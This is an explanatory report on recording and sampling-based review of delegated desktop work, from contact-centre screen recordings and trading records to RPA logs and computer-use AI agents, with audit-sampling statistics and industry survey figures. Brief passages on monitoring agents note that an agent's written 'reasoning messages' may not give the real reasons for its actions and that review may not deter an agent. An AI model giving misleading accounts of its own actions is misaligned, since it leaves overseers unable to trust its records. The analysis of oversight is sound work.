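# Recording and Reviewing Delegated Desktop Work: Contact Centres, Trading Floors, Software Bots and AI Agents

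## What is recorded, and how recording differs from reviewing

Organisations that hand desktop work to other people or software often keep a recording of it. Contact centres, which handle a company's customer calls and messages, store audio and sometimes video of the worker's screen. Investment firms store traders' calls and chats. Software bots write logs as they run, and universities and testing bodies film candidates who sit exams at home. Computer-use agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by reading a screen and operating a mouse, keyboard or browser, now produce session recordings too.

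Someone can review any of these recordings later. Whether a recording exists is a separate question from how often anyone reviews it, what they find, and whether the possibility of review changes how people work.

### One refund, three records

Amazon Connect, a cloud contact-centre system from Amazon Web Services (AWS), can record a worker's desktop while the worker finds a customer's order, checks that it qualifies for a refund and issues the money. The company has to switch screen recording on first. AWS's *Set up and review agent screen recordings in Connect Customer Contact Lens* gives the example of a manager reviewing refunds: most workers take two minutes, but one takes four, so the manager watches that worker's screen to learn why. The recording is an ordinary video file. It shows every open application on up to three monitors, at five frames a second and about 1.5 megabytes a minute,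 according to AWS's *Frequently asked questions about Amazon Connect screen recording capabilities*. A four-minute refund therefore produces about 1,200 frames and six megabytes of video. A viewer can see the worker open the wrong form or hunt through menus, but has to guess the reason or ask.

A bot built with robotic process automation (RPA) does the same job by repeating scripted steps in ordinary desktop programs. IGT Solutions' *Automating BSP Refund for US Airline* (2019), a vendor's account of its own product, describes a bot that works alongside a repository holding each refund application and its status. In a listing for a similar product, IGT Solutions says the software checks eligibility, validates the amount, approves the payment and passes cases it cannot settle to a person. The RPA platform also keeps its own log. UiPath, a widely used RPA platform, logs the start and end of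 each run and each transaction, and any error that stops the run (UiPath, *Types of logs*). It automatically logs the values the bot reads and types only at a more detailed logging level than the default. Unless the designer has added messages, the standard log shows when a refund began and ended but very little about what was on the screen.

A computer-use agent gets its instruction in plain language and works out the clicks itself. Microsoft's *Monitor computer use* describes the records kept by Copilot Studio, the company's product for building such agents. The refund would leave a screenshot for each step, a timed list of actions and a running text of "reasoning messages". This record is closer to the worker's video than to the bot's log, with an added written commentary that may not give the real reasons for the clicks.

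### Four established settings

In a contact centre, the delegating party is a company that employs the workers directly or through an outsourcing firm. Contact centres mainly record audio. Newer systems synchronise it with a recording of the worker's screen and also capture email, web chat and the paperwork after a call, according to ContactBabel's *Quality & Call Recording* (2026), a chapter of a British industry survey sponsored by a software vendor. Team leaders and managers do much of the listening, and large centres also have quality and compliance teams. Access depends on permissions. On Amazon Connect, for example, AWS provides a security profile that lets managers play calls and read transcripts. Workers may not know during which contacts the system is recording their screens, since it doesn't notify them unless the company builds a notice.

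On a trading floor, clients delegate orders to a firm, which delegates them to its traders. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the markets. Its *SYSC 10A Recording telephone conversations and electronic communications* requires a firm to take all reasonable steps to record relevant phone conversations and keep copies of electronic messages on any equipment it supplies or permits. The firm must keep these records for five years, or up to seven if the FCA asks. Compliance staff monitor them, often with software that searches messages for listed words, a practice mentioned in Linklaters' *FCA finds senior managers among those breaching communication policies*. Clients can ask for copies of their own conversations, and the FCA can ask for them too.

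RPA moves a scripted procedure from an office team to a bot, often on a machine that nobody is watching. Most of the record is text logs. UiPath's platform can also capture these unattended runs, either as a video of the last three minutes or as screenshots from the moments before a failure. Video is off by default, and watching a recording requires a viewing permission for the job's folder. UiPath presents the feature as a troubleshooting tool for failed jobs and recommends recording every job only for brief periods. A bot that pays the wrong customer without raising an error may therefore leave no video or screenshots.

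Remote exams fit the word "delegation" less well, because candidates sit them on their own behalf. Instead of placing an invigilator in the room, the university or certifying body typically has software record the candidate's webcam, microphone and screen. The software may also flag moments that look suspicious. Staff of the exam-monitoring company, or the candidate's own teachers, can then review the recording. Remote exams are included here because, as in the other settings, an institution has to use a recording to judge computer work that it did not watch.

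The settings record different things, so findings from one apply only partly to another. Contact centres record audio and sometimes the screen. Trading rules cover calls and messages but not screens, so the records show what traders said to one another and to clients but not where they clicked. Bots leave logs with occasional screenshots. A reviewer can catch an open proposal to break a rule just by listening to the recorded call. With a screen recording, the reviewer may be unable to tell a wrongful refund from a proper one without also knowing what the customer was owed.

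### From capture to action

Recording work has an effect only after five steps: capture, storage, selection, review and action. Any of these can fail while the others work.

Recordings can be missing or incomplete for mundane reasons. On Amazon Connect, a screen recording may never appear if the worker closes the browser at the start of a contact, before the first data reach Amazon's servers. AWS's *Amazon Connect now provides agent screen recording status tracking* (2026) announced a near-real-time report that shows companies which recordings succeeded and which failed, with a code for the cause. On UiPath, if a job pauses and later resumes, the video covers only the part after the pause.

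Recordings can be reviewed only for as long as they are stored. UiPath's Enterprise plans keep videos of failed jobs for 14 days and those of successful jobs for seven. Microsoft's detailed computer-use logs are also kept for seven days unless the customer changes the setting, though the agent's transcript, with basic logs and screenshots, is controlled separately. Traders' calls are kept much longer, for five years.

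Selection is choosing which of the surviving recordings to open. A supervisor may draw them at random, take a few for each worker, follow up complaints, or let software pick. According to ContactBabel, nobody can listen to every call, so many centres transcribe all of them and search the text for the ones worth hearing. In review, a person watches or listens to a recording and forms a judgement. Action is whatever is done as a result, such as coaching the worker, reversing the refund, correcting the bot's script or opening a disciplinary case, though presumably a review often leads to no action.

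Security standards treat most of these steps separately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a catalogue of security controls, and FedRAMP, the federal programme that vets cloud services, reproduces the part on logging in *Audit and Accountability (AU)*. The catalogue has a different control for each of generating records, providing storage for them, retaining them, searching them and reviewing them. The review control requires an organisation to examine its records at a frequency it sets itself. Another control covers recording or viewing the content of a whole user session, and is the closest in the catalogue to screen recording. FedRAMP's baselines include event logging and review but not this control.

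Financial regulators also distinguish between keeping records and reviewing them. The FCA's rules require firms to monitor their records periodically, "in a proportionate and risk-based manner", but do not specify a percentage. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA (2016), told firms to base the frequency and scope of monitoring on factors such as the volume of client orders, the types of client and the likelihood of misconduct. A firm that must record every relevant call can therefore comply while its staff listen to a small fraction of them.

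### Detection, deterrence and reconstruction

The same recording can serve different purposes. Detection is finding a fault or violation by reviewing the recording. Deterrence is a fall in violations because people expect that someone may check. Reconstruction is using the recording to establish what happened after something else, such as a customer's complaint or a regulator's inquiry, has raised suspicion.

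Regulators have all of these in mind. When traders began working from home during the pandemic, the FCA's *Market Watch 66* (2021) warned firms that gaps in recording would weaken efforts to deter and detect market abuse, remove evidence for settling disputes with clients and hamper enforcement. American law on swaps, a type of derivative contract, emphasises reconstruction. The eCFR's *§ 23.202 Daily trading records* requires dealers to keep records that are complete enough for a "comprehensive and accurate trade reconstruction" of each swap and searchable by transaction and counterparty. Contact centres also reconstruct events, on a smaller scale, when a supervisor replays a call to settle what a customer was promised.

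Each purpose depends on different steps. Reconstruction needs capture and long storage but hardly any routine review, because the investigator can use the complaint to identify which recording to open. By default, UiPath videos and Microsoft's detailed logs are not kept long enough to help when a customer notices a wrong refund on a card statement a month later. Detection depends on selection and review, however complete the archive is.

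Any deterrent effect of recording depends on what workers believe. A worker who does not know about the recording has no reason to behave differently, and one who knows about it but has never heard of anyone being questioned over a recording may not either. A firm could in principle deter people with very little review if they overestimate how much takes place. Deterrence is the hardest of the purposes to measure because the violations it prevents leave no recording. A low count of detected faults could mean that people are behaving well or that reviewers are missing faults.

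### Coverage and review rate

Two fractions distinguish recording from reviewing. Coverage is the share of all work that the organisation records. The review rate is the share of recorded work that a person later examines.

If a contact centre handles 10,000 refunds in a month, records 8,000 of them and has its quality team watch 160 of the recordings, its coverage is 80% and its review rate is 2%. Reviewers therefore see 1.6% of all refunds, which is the product of the two rates.

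Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 refunds were wrong, that the centre was as likely to record these as any others, and that the team picks recordings to review at random. About 40 of the wrong refunds would then be on file, and the centre could reconstruct them if a customer complained. But the team would find an average of only 0.8 of them a month, even if it caught every fault in the recordings it reviewed.

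If the company buys more storage and records everything, coverage rises to 100%. The same team still watches 160 recordings, so the review rate falls to 1.6% and the expected number of wrong refunds caught stays at 0.8. The extra storage helps the company reconstruct what happened, since all 50 wrong refunds are now on file, but it doesn't help detect them. To catch more, the company needs either more reviewers or a better way of choosing what they watch.

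The distinction matters because a centre that says "we record all calls" has not said what share of them it reviews. Two thirds of the centres in ContactBabel's survey that use call recording record every call.

### Why computer-use agents invite the comparison

Computer-use agents do delegated work through the same windows as people. Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)* says, "If a person can use an app or website, computer use can too." An office can give an agent the refund queue that a worker handled the week before, in the same program. Microsoft's *Computer using agents now deliver more secure UI automation* presents session replay and action logs as a way for operations, security and compliance teams to inspect an agent's behaviour step by step, roughly as a contact-centre manager does with a screen recording. Microsoft's *Supercharge Your Agents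 with Computer Use in Copilot Studio* says, however, that only the agent's owner can open the screenshots and messages in its history, though full audit logs can go to Microsoft's compliance software.

We might therefore learn something about what recorded agents will need from decades of experience with recorded people and a shorter record with bots. There are several reasons why we might not, and an early RPA project illustrates some of them. Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015), in *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2*, studied the British mobile operator's use of software from Blue Prism, which sponsored the research. One of the first two tasks that O2 gave to a bot, in 2010, was applying credits to customers' accounts, which is similar to issuing refunds. The bot processed so many transactions so quickly that the company's fraud and security team began looking for an intruder.

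Speed and volume are both differences to test. By April 2015 O2 had more than 160 bots handling between 400,000 and 500,000 transactions a month. As volume grew, a review team of fixed size would have reviewed a smaller share of the transactions.

Third, copies of a bot are identical, so they all lack the same rules, whereas one worker's misjudgement stays with that worker. Some O2 customers, eager for a new iPhone, pre-ordered it more than once. A person would probably have guessed that they wanted one phone, but the bot had no rule for this and sent them several. Copies of an AI agent built on one model may share faults in a similar way. That could make a small sample of sessions more informative than it would be for a workforce of individuals, but the damage could also have spread widely before anyone draws the sample.

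Finally, the prospect of a check can deter a contact-centre worker or a trader, who could lose a job, a bonus or a reputation. A computer-use agent has no career to lose, and it is not obvious what, if anything, would deter it instead.

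## Theory: what a sample of recordings can reveal

A quality team that watches 160 of 8,000 refund recordings will miss most of the wrong refunds, but it can still learn roughly how often refunds go wrong. Catching violations and estimating how common they are require different numbers of reviews, and often different ways of choosing which recordings to watch. Food inspectors, financial auditors and factories that buy components in bulk have the same problem, and their manuals contain most of the necessary formulas.

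### The chance of seeing at least one violation

Suppose that a fraction p of recordings contain a violation and a supervisor opens one at random. The chance that it is clean is 1 − p. If the supervisor opens n recordings and each is a separate draw, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of contacts contain a violation, a supervisor who reviews five has a chance of 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%, of seeing at least one. At five reviews a month, finding the first would take 20 months on average. The refund team, which reviews 160 refunds a month, has a 55% chance of seeing at least one error in a month if 0.5% of refunds are wrong.

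The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) plans its testing with the same formula. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020) solves it for n, given a desired probability P of finding something:

n = log(1 − P) / log(1 − p)

Reviewers need to check 299 contacts to have a 95% chance of finding a violation that affects 1% of contacts. FSIS rounds this to 300. The number falls to 29 if the violation affects 10% of contacts and rises to 2,995 if it affects 0.1%, so a violation that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many reviews to find.

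PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the US regulator that oversees company auditors, states that the number of items in an archive has virtually no effect on the sample size needed, unless the archive is very small. A sample of 299 has about the same chance of finding a 1% problem among ten million contacts as among 10,000. Either sample will contain about three violations, which leaves nearly 100,000 undiscovered in the larger archive. The formula doesn't work for a very small archive because the draws can no longer be treated as independent. If one worker handled 100 calls and mishandled exactly one of them, a supervisor would need to hear 95 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

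These calculations assume that the reviewer recognises every violation they see. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may examine every document and still miss a misstatement. If the reviewer notices a violation with probability d, p × d replaces p in the formula. A reviewer who misses half of the violations needs 598 reviews instead of 299.

### What a clean sample proves

A supervisor who has found no violations in a sample may still want to know how high the violation rate could be. One way to estimate this is to set the chance of a clean sample, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and solve for p. The solution is the highest violation rate at which a sample would still come out clean at least one time in 20. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the solution is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

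*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) credits the rule to the Canadian statistician Hanley and recommends it for samples larger than 30. The article applies it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% in one series and 12% in another.

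If 300 reviewed recordings are all clean, we can be 95% confident that the violation rate is no higher than about 1%. With 60 clean reviews the limit is 5%, and the PCAOB uses this case as its example of a sample that can support a 5% limit. Five reviews are too few for the rule of three, but the exact calculation gives a limit of 45% if all five are clean. A worker who breaks a rule in 45% of calls still has a one in 20 chance that all five calls reviewed in a month will be clean.

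The figure 3/n is an upper bound, not an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using conservative upper bounds in later decisions may backfire, and they recommend drawing on whatever else is known. If a contact centre found two violations in its last 10,000 randomly chosen reviews, it would be odd to plan for a rate of 1% because this month's 300 were clean.

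Finding a first violation raises the upper limit on the violation rate less than one might expect. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, reproduced from an American accountancy guide, puts that limit for 300 items at 1.0% with no violations, 1.6% with one and 2.1% with two. The bigger change is to the lower limit, because zero is no longer a credible rate. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.1/n to 4.7/n after the first occurrence.

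### How many faults to tolerate

The weight given to a single violation should depend on how serious it is. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* describes audits in which the inspectors expect full compliance, and one defective item counts as the discovery of an impropriety. That approach suits a violation such as a worker copying down card numbers, but it would be absurd for a forgotten greeting.

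Factories usually tolerate a few defects in a batch. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, defines a plan by the number of items to inspect, n, and the largest number of defects, c, at which the buyer still accepts the batch. *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards institute NIST, works through a plan that inspects 52 items and allows up to three defects. Under this plan, the buyer accepts 99.8% of batches in which 1% of items are defective, 74% of those with 5% and 22% of those with 10%. The producer risks having a good batch rejected, and the buyer risks accepting a bad one. Lowering c shifts risk from the buyer to the producer.

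If c is zero, a batch is accepted only when its sample is clean, which has probability (1 − p)^n. *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*, from the American national laboratory PNNL, therefore treats discovery sampling as another interpretation of the model behind "accept on zero" plans.

A contact centre could treat a week's refunds as a batch and watch all of them whenever the sample fails. The workload would be very uneven, and a review team of fixed size would be overwhelmed when quality dropped sharply. Under NIST's plan for batches of 10,000, inspecting every rejected batch in full means inspecting an average of 753 items per batch when 3% are defective and 7,779 when 10% are.

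### Team averages and individual scores

Contact centres also use samples to score people. Suppose that a worker's calls would meet the centre's standard 80% of the time if a reviewer heard them all. The pass rate in a sample of n calls will differ from 80% by luck, and the standard error measures the typical size of the difference:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 0.8 and five reviews, the standard error is √(0.16 / 5), or about 18 percentage points. For a team of 40 such workers with five reviews each, n is 200 and the standard error falls to about 3 points. Five reviews per worker are therefore enough for a usable team average, but they leave each worker's own score nearly useless.

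If all 40 workers are equally good, with a true pass rate of 80%, about 13 of them will score 100% in a typical month, and 10 or 11 will score 60% or less. A manager who ranks them will see differences in skill that don't exist, and most of the low scorers will seem to improve the next month whether or not anyone coaches them.

A small sample can also hide a real difference between workers. If one worker's true pass rate is 90% and another's is 70%, and each gets five reviews a month, the better worker will score higher in only about two months out of three. The two will tie in 24% of months, and the weaker worker will score higher in 10%.

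Reducing the standard error for one worker to 5 points takes 64 reviews. A centre that reviews five recordings a month could pool a year's reviews to get 60, provided that the worker's performance hadn't changed much during the year. But if the same reviewer marks everyone 5 points too low, the team average will be 5 points too low no matter how large the sample is.

### Choosing which recordings to open

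Random selection gives every recording the same chance of being reviewed, so the violation rate among the reviewed recordings is the best estimate of the rate in the archive. That estimate does not cover work that the organisation never recorded. For example, a random sample of a trader's recorded calls cannot show what the trader said on a private phone. PCAOB makes the same point about accounts, where an auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones.

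Many samples that look random are not. Select Statistics' *Using Statistical Sampling for Monitoring Call Centre Quality*, a consultancy's note, describes a company that monitors calls only during office hours, when customers may have different questions from those who ring in the evening. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), the Australian version of the international standard, allows auditors to pick items haphazardly, but not if they intend to apply probability theory to the result. It also discourages reviewing a block of consecutive items, because adjacent items tend to be alike. Taking every 50th recording is acceptable if no pattern in the queue repeats at the same interval.

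Missing recordings are another source of bias. The contacts that Amazon Connect fails to record because a worker closed the browser too soon may not be typical, and a reviewer who draws one will be tempted to replace it with a contact that was recorded. AUASB tells auditors to count an item as a deviation if they can neither examine it nor find a suitable alternative check, for instance because the paperwork is lost. The same rule for recordings would stop a worker from improving a score by losing a recording.

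Stratified selection divides the archive into groups and samples each one separately. Suppose 500 of 10,000 refunds are large and 9,500 are small, and the team reviews 80 of each. It finds eight wrong refunds among the large ones, or 10%, and two among the small ones, or 2.5%. Pooling the samples gives ten in 160, or 6.3%, which is too high because large refunds are only a twentieth of the archive. Weighting each group by its share of the archive gives the correct estimate of 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2.5%, or about 2.9%. With this weighting, the team can review a larger share of the refunds where more money is at stake and still estimate the overall rate. Stratifying can also reduce the number of reviews needed if the items within each group are similar.

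Risk-based selection targets the recordings most likely to contain a violation, such as those involving large refunds, new workers or customers who complained. If the team reviews only those, no weighting can recover the overall rate, because the other recordings had no chance of selection. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the regulator PCAOB, lets auditors pick suspicious or error-prone items but says that they cannot project the results to the whole population. If 20 of 100 targeted reviews turn up a violation, the overall rate could be 20%, 2% or 0.2%. If the count later rises from 20 to 30, behaviour may have worsened, or the team may have become better at guessing where to look.

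Targeted review also tends to confirm the assumption behind it. A team that reviews only new workers will find violations only by new workers, which seems to justify continuing to review only them. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a similar problem on a large scale, since it uses audits both to catch people who misreport their taxes and to estimate the "tax gap" between what taxpayers owe and what they pay. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson et al., 2022) describes work with the IRS on ways to select audits that serve both purposes. One method gave an unbiased estimate of the gap and brought in about as much money as the methods it was compared with. A contact centre could use a cruder method, such as assigning most of its reviewers to risky recordings and a few to a random sample of all recordings.

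### Flags and the base rate

Software can do the targeting by flagging recordings that look suspicious. Its sensitivity is the share of violations it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent sessions it flags.

If 100 of 10,000 sessions (1%) contain a violation, software with 80% sensitivity flags 80 of them. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags 495 of the 9,900 sessions without a violation. Only about one in seven of the 575 flags is correct, because sessions without a violation are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than true ones. If only 0.1% of sessions contained a violation, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct.

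Now suppose the organisation reviews a random 11% of the flagged sessions, a figure from remote exams. Its reviewers open 63 sessions and, if they make no mistakes, find about nine violations. Of the other 91, the software missed 20, and the remaining 71 or so were flagged but never reviewed. The overall catch rate is the product of the rates at each stage, 0.80 × 0.11 × 1, or just under 9%.

Flagging still helps a great deal. If the same reviewers opened 63 sessions at random from the full 10,000, they would find a violation in fewer than two rounds out of three. Reducing false positives may be the best way to improve the system further. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% would shorten the queue to 179 flags, and the original 63 reviews would then catch about 28 violations. Doubling the number of reviews instead would catch about 18. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would catch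 only about 11, because the same 63 reviews would be spread over a slightly longer queue.

Of the flagged sessions reviewed, 14% turn out to be violations, while the true rate across all sessions is 1%, so the organisation cannot estimate its error rate from the flags alone. Nor can it estimate the software's sensitivity from them, because the missed violations are all among the 9,425 sessions without a flag. To find them, it would have to review some unflagged sessions at random. Only 20 of those sessions contain violations, so a random sample of 300 would have slightly less than an even chance of including at least one.

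### When the prospect of review deters

Consider a worker who could gain an amount g from a wrongful refund and who cares only about money. The firm reviews a share r of sessions, the reviewer notices a violation with probability d, and a worker who is caught suffers a penalty F. The expected penalty is the product of the three, so the refund is not worth the risk if

g < r × d × F

Suppose a worker gains £50 from a violation, 2% of recordings are reviewed, and the reviewer notices half of the violations in them. The worker then has a 1% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed £5,000 to deter the violation. Losing the job would probably be enough, but a written warning might not.

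If nobody opens the recordings, r is zero and so is the right-hand side. Sharper video may raise d and the threat of dismissal raises F, but neither changes the result while r is zero. Because r is the chance that anyone opens the recording for any reason, customer complaints can keep it above zero in a firm with no routine review. Complaints protect well against a worker who underpays customers, but they do little against one who sends refunds to friends, because the friends won't complain.

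The worker acts on a belief about r, which may be far from the true figure, and on a guess about which sessions the firm will check. If a supervisor always listens to the first five calls of the month, r is 1 for those calls and 0 for the rest. Besides its statistical advantage, random selection keeps the worker from knowing which calls will go unchecked. An obvious check can also distort what the reviewer sees, and the PCAOB cautions that people may carry out a procedure differently when an auditor is watching.

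The timing of reviews also matters. Suppose the penalty is £6,000, enough to deter a single £50 violation with a 1% chance of being caught, but the team reviews only at the end of the month. A worker who plans 100 wrongful refunds would gain £5,000. The chance that the team catches at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and the worker can lose the job only once, so the expected penalty is about £3,800, which is less than the gain. The firm can fix this by reviewing continuously, so that the fraud ends when someone first notices it, or by recovering the money.

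The inequality leaves out honesty, shame and fear of risk, which may stop people from cheating even when the inequality implies they would gain. Field experiments have tested how strongly people respond to checking.

### Independent and repeated errors

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that violations occur independently, but they often cluster. Two firms could each have violations in 1% of contacts. In the first, every worker commits a violation in 1% of their contacts, while in the second, 1% of workers commit one in every contact and the rest never do. A supervisor who reviews 300 contacts by a single randomly chosen worker has a 95% chance of seeing a violation in the first firm but only a 1% chance in the second. Reviewing one contact from each of 300 workers gives a 95% chance in both. When a few workers commit most of the violations, spreading reviews across more workers matters more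 than increasing the number of reviews.

A software bot is an extreme case of clustering. If its script enters the wrong tax code on every refund, a competent reviewer will find the fault in the first refund examined, and the next thousand reviews will add nothing. Auditors already make use of this. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, on auditing internal controls, says that fully automated controls are generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure. An auditor who has tested one may rely on it the next year without repeating the test, after verifying that it hasn't changed and that the company properly controls changes to its programs. The auditor must also consider any data outside the program that the control depends on, such as a table of interest rates. This approach suits a computer-use agent less well than a scripted bot, because the agent works out its clicks afresh each time.

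Testing once finds faults that occur in every run, but it can easily miss those that need an unusual trigger. The PCAOB describes an automated control that works until someone posts a negative amount, because its designer assumed that the file would contain only positive ones. O2's bot had a similar fault, which appeared only when a customer pre-ordered the same phone more than once.

If the trigger, a negative amount, occurs in one run out of 10,000, then 3,000 random reviews have only a 26% chance of including it, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000. Every clean review is accurate, but the bot will still fail each time the trigger appears. Searching the logs for negative amounts and opening those runs, or testing the bot with a negative amount, would take less work.

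The same applies once a reviewer has found a fault. AUASB notes that deviations often share a feature, such as a location, product line or period, and that the auditor may then decide to examine every item with that feature. If one of the bot's refunds with a negative amount failed, that would be reason enough to open all the other refunds with negative amounts.

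## Surveys: how contact centres sample, score and use recordings

The refund centre that reviews 2% of its recordings is an invented example. Surveys of managers give a rough idea of what real contact centres do, although most come from organisations with something to sell. ContactBabel surveyed 215 British managers and directors in January and February 2026. Enghouse Interactive, which sells call recording and automated quality software, sponsored the survey report's chapter on recording. COPC Inc.'s *Contact Center Quality Assurance* (2022) provides an older baseline, with answers from more than 900 executives around the world in late 2021. COPC sells consulting and certifies contact centres against its own standard. *What Contact Centres are Doing Right Now* (2024), from the British trade magazine Call Centre Helper, covers more than 200 centres, and a software vendor sponsored its chapter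 on quality.

### What centres record

In the British survey, 96% of centres record calls, and ContactBabel's *US Contact Center Decision-Makers' Guide* (2026) found the same share among 207 American managers. Of the British centres that record, 33% leave some calls out. Most of these can choose by the kind of call, skipping calls to the human resources department, for example, and some choose by the number the customer dialled or called from. Even a centre that records every call may pause the recording while a customer reads out a card number.

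Screen recording was much less common than audio recording in 2021. In COPC Inc.'s survey, 90% of executives said that their centres monitored workers through captured audio and 58% by sitting beside them, but only 41% captured screens. If a worker tells a customer that a £40 refund is on its way, the audio captures that statement, but only the screen shows whether the worker typed 40 or 400, opened the right customer's account, or issued any refund at all. A screen recording can also show whether a long silence came from a slow system or from a worker looking for a form. It can continue after the customer hangs up, while the worker writes notes and finishes the paperwork.

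Back-office work, such as processing claims, often involves no call, so audio misses it completely. In ContactBabel's survey, 30% of centres do back-office work without evaluating its quality. Only 8% think that they evaluate it very effectively, against 40% for inbound calls. Quality teams therefore pay rather little attention to the work that most resembles what software bots and computer-use agents do. (ContactBabel's text gives 42% for inbound calls where its chart gives 40%, because the text leaves out the 5% of centres that had nothing to rate. Most of the differences between its text and its charts have the same explanation.)

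### How many contacts a person reviews

In late 2021, 58% of executives surveyed by COPC Inc. said their centres monitored each worker weekly, and another 30% said monthly. A weekly check could cover one call or ten. *Most Contact Centres Monitor Less Than Six Calls Per Agent Every Month* (Robinson) gives the number of calls monitored per agent, based on a webinar poll of 115 people in March 2013. *In Busy Periods, 45% of Contact Centres Monitor 2-4 Call Per Agent* (Robinson, 2013) gives the same audience's answers for busy periods.

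| Calls reviewed per worker per month | Usual practice | Busy periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 7% | 15% |
| 2–4 | 34% | 45% |
| 5–6 | 26% | 18% |
| 7–10 | 19% | 12% |
| 11 or more | 14% | 10% |

The median contact centre usually reviews five or six calls per worker, but only two to four in busy periods, when hurried workers may make more mistakes.

The poll is small and old, but practitioners still give similar numbers. In Call Centre Helper's *Determining the Right Number of Calls Analysed*, several contributors describe four to eight calls a month as standard. Others review 10, 15 or 50 to 60, and the article cites an unnamed survey in which "more than 10" was the most common answer, given by 36%. One contributor complains that people defend their numbers as "industry best practice" when the industry has no clear consensus.

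Staffing offers a rough check on these figures. A typical outsourced centre has two quality staff for every 100 workers, according to COPC Inc. *Contact Center AI*, a page by the software vendor Avaamo, estimates that a review takes 15 to 30 minutes and that a full-time reviewer completes 15 to 20 a day. If they did nothing else, two reviewers would complete 600 to 800 reviews in a month of 20 working days, or six to eight per worker. Supervisors add some reviews in many centres, but meetings and reports take up reviewers' time. The staffing therefore allows about four to eight reviews per worker each month. The contributor to Call Centre Helper who alone reviews 15 calls a month for each of 50 workers would need to finish nearly 40 a day.

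The review rate depends on how many calls each worker takes. Another contributor mentions workers who handle 50 or more calls a day, or about 1,000 a month. Four to eight reviews a month would cover 0.4% to 0.8% of those calls. If calls are long and a worker takes only 20 a day, the same number of reviews would cover 1% to 2%.

Many articles nevertheless say that centres review "1 to 3%" of calls, or close to it. Vonage, which sells contact-centre software, puts the acceptable range at 1–4%. Tyagi, writing on the blog of another vendor, Webex, gives 2 to 3 percent in *The Quality Intelligence Revolution*. The research firm Gartner gives 2% to 5% in *Evaluate 100% of Service Interactions With Auto QA*, and the analyst Ian Jacobs recalls "the land of 2 percent" in *Too Much, Too Little, Too Late* (2026). None of them cites a source.

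*Less than 2% of Interactions Evaluated for Quality Purposes* (Jones, 2016) reports the nearest match, a September 2016 poll of 113 people at a webinar. Of these, 35% said that their centres evaluated 1% of interactions or less, 33% said one or two percent, and 32% said more. There is no evidence that the popular figure came from this poll, and the audience had come to hear about software for analysing calls. The evidence supports "about 1%, and often less in busy centres" better than 3% as a description of ordinary practice.

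In COPC Inc.'s survey, 63% of centres select contacts at random and 25% let the reviewer choose. The other 12% include centres that combine a random sample with targeted listening. COPC's standard requires an unbiased method, which is hard to reconcile with letting reviewers choose, since a reviewer with a quota may well prefer short calls. Two thirds of centres also monitor new workers more often than experienced ones. This is sensible for training, but it makes the centre's average score too low unless someone corrects for the larger share of beginners in the sample.

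ContactBabel, by contrast, argues against random selection because most of the benefit of quality monitoring comes from the best and worst calls, which a small random sample is unlikely to include. That is true and a good reason to use targeted listening for coaching, but it does not justify using the resulting scores to compare workers or assess how the centre is doing.

### From recording to score

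Reviewers use a scorecard to give each recording a numerical score. Suppose a centre marks refund calls on five items: greeting the customer (10 points), finding out what went wrong (30), explaining the refund (30), tone (20) and leaving usable notes (10). A worker who forgets the greeting and leaves no notes scores 80. The scorecard would also have critical items, which might include checking the customer's identity and refunding the right amount. These carry no points because missing any one of them fails the contact. A worker who scored 80 but never checked the caller's identity would therefore fail.

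COPC Inc. sorts critical errors into three types. A customer-critical error, such as a wrong answer, harms the customer. A business-critical error costs the company money or sales, and a compliance-critical error breaks a law or regulation. COPC's standard requires centres to measure each type separately, and 74% of the executives said they did. A single average score can hide a critical error. On the imaginary scorecard, ten calls that each lack a greeting average 90, and so do nine perfect calls combined with one in which the worker gave a stranger access to an account.

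Scorecards also go out of date. In 2024 Call Centre Helper found that 13.9% of centres had never changed their questions. A year later the share was 4.7%, according to Call Centre Helper's *How to Level Up Your QA Programme in 2026*. If a centre changes its refund policy but not its scorecard, reviewers will mark workers down for following the new rules.

Because two reviewers can hear the same call differently, centres calibrate them. Several people score one recording separately, compare their marks item by item and agree on how to treat the differences. In COPC Inc.'s survey, 89% of executives had such a process, and more than three quarters said it took place at least monthly. About 86% considered their calibration effective, but they were rating their own centres. COPC's standard also requires centres to compare each reviewer's marks numerically with a reference score for every item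 at least once a quarter.

Lack of time is the usual obstacle. In a 2024 Call Centre Helper survey that asked what people would most like to change about quality monitoring, 40.2% wanted more time for analysing and calibrating. The share fell to 20.8% in 2025, but that year's most popular answer, automated or real-time review, had barely featured in 2024, so the drop may reflect a different list of options. ContactBabel found that lack of time to analyse data was a problem of some kind for 90% of managers. It was a major problem for 42% according to the text and 40% according to the chart, and a change of base doesn't explain the difference. The chart gives 42% for a neighbouring complaint, lack of time to coach and train, so the figure in the text may have been taken from the wrong line.

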